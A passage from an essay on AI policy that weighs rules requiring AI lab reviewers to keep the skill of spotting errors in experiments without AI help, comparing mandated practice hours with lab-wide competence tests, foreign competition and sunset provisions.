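Employees have no legal power to require practice, but they may still influence labs. Amodei writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such conversations, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which could mislead its competitors about what matters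 to recruits. Recruits could do the same with practice time, but saying they cared about it would be enough for other labs to start offering it. Researchers already at a lab could tell recruits whether it actually gave them the time.

### Hours or demonstrated competence

A practice mandate could require a set number of hours, or it could require reviewers to show what they can do without AI. A rule on hours is simple to write, and a lab knows in advance how much staff time it will take. However, nobody has evidence for the right number. A researcher required to practice two hours a week could also spend them on tasks she finds easy, and an inspector couldn't tell from the time sheets.

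A rule on competence would measure what matters more directly than a rule on practice. Without using AI, reviewers would read a set of experiments, some with planted errors, and the lab would have to reach a minimum score. It could do so through practice, more engaged use of AI, moving people between teams, or hiring. If its reviewers stayed good without practice, as the experienced doctors in the Norwegian colonoscopy trial seem to have done, the lab would lose only the time spent on the test. Eight hours of testing a year would take about 0.4% of working time and set a lab back by a day and a half.

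However, a short test is an unreliable measure of an individual's skill. In the earlier example, researchers in good practice catch 60% of hidden errors and those out of practice catch 40%. If each reviewer faces ten errors and must find at least five to pass, about 37% of those out of practice will pass and 17% of those in good practice will fail. A rule that barred people who failed from approving experiments would often bar the wrong people.

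The same test is far more reliable for a whole lab than for one reviewer. If 20 reviewers are given ten errors each, and the lab must find half of the 200 to pass, a lab of rusty reviewers would pass less than 1% of the time, and a lab of good ones would fail less than 1% of the time. These figures assume the results are independent, so the reviewers should not all get the same ten errors. A regulator could therefore grade labs and let them decide which reviewers need help.

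A test of this kind needs several safeguards:

- Someone outside the lab should choose which reviewers take it, or the lab will send its best.
- The score should count sound experiments that a reviewer wrongly rejects, or she could pass by rejecting everything.
- Somebody has to make sure that people really work without AI, which Shen and Tamkin found hard in their pilot studies.
- Some of the flawed experiments should contain real mistakes that a lab discovered only later, which would partly answer the objection that finding planted errors may not predict finding real ones.

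The two kinds of rule can also work together. A lab that passed would not have to do any practice hours, and one that failed would have to do a fixed number until it passed. Nuclear regulators treat operators who miss their required shifts similarly. Only labs that had shown they needed practice would have to do it, and a regulator would not have to guess how much practice everyone should do.

### Whether a national rule would help foreign rivals

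A US rule would bind American labs and leave Chinese ones free to spend every hour on research. Parekh reports Amodei's estimate that US labs are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. If practice took 18 days a year, it would use up a six-month lead in about ten years. A yearly test alone would take decades to do so. Most American labs' nearest rivals are other American labs, which the same rule would slow equally.

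In Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei answers the objection by saying that the United States has other ways to slow China and a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions. This argument is stronger for practice than for most of his proposals, because practice takes so little time. A wait of 60 to 90 days after each much stronger model could delay a lab far more.

The objection is stronger against the rules as a group. A lab might face practice hours, a waiting period, several audits and a review before each training run. Even if each is defensible, together they could take months. Legislators who can impose only a limited delay might reasonably choose precautions with better evidence behind them. A test is easier to justify on those grounds than an hours requirement, because it takes less time and would produce some of the missing evidence.

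Smaller developers could also suffer. Desai warns that they may be unable to afford expensive audits, and a test costs nearly as much to design for 20 reviewers as for 500. Amodei's proposal would avoid most of this problem by covering only companies near the frontier.

### Whether the rule would go out of date

Judging by the nuclear training rule and the Morse test, a law that required researchers to practice a particular skill could be obsolete before it took effect and then stay in force for years.

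Lawmakers can avoid much of this by leaving most details out of the law. It could require each lab to show, at fixed intervals, that the people who approve its research can find serious errors without AI. Evaluators would choose the errors and replace them every few months with mistakes that current models make. If models stopped making one kind of mistake, evaluators would drop it from the test, and labs would have no reason to keep practicing for it.

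The law could also say when the requirement ends. Evaluators could have the lab's best checking model review the same experiments both alone and with a human reviewer. As long as the pair finds serious errors that the model alone misses, the reviewer's skill is worth preserving. If human reviewers add nothing over several rounds, the requirement could lapse without a vote.

Such a result could have two explanations. The model might be finding nearly every error, in which case the lab could safely stop testing its reviewers. Or the model and the reviewers might be missing the same errors, in which case more practice would not help and the lab would have no working check. Evaluators can tell these cases apart because they know how many errors were planted. In the second case, a regulator would have grounds to make the lab use slower, plainer methods that people can follow, which would cost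 the lab much more than practice.
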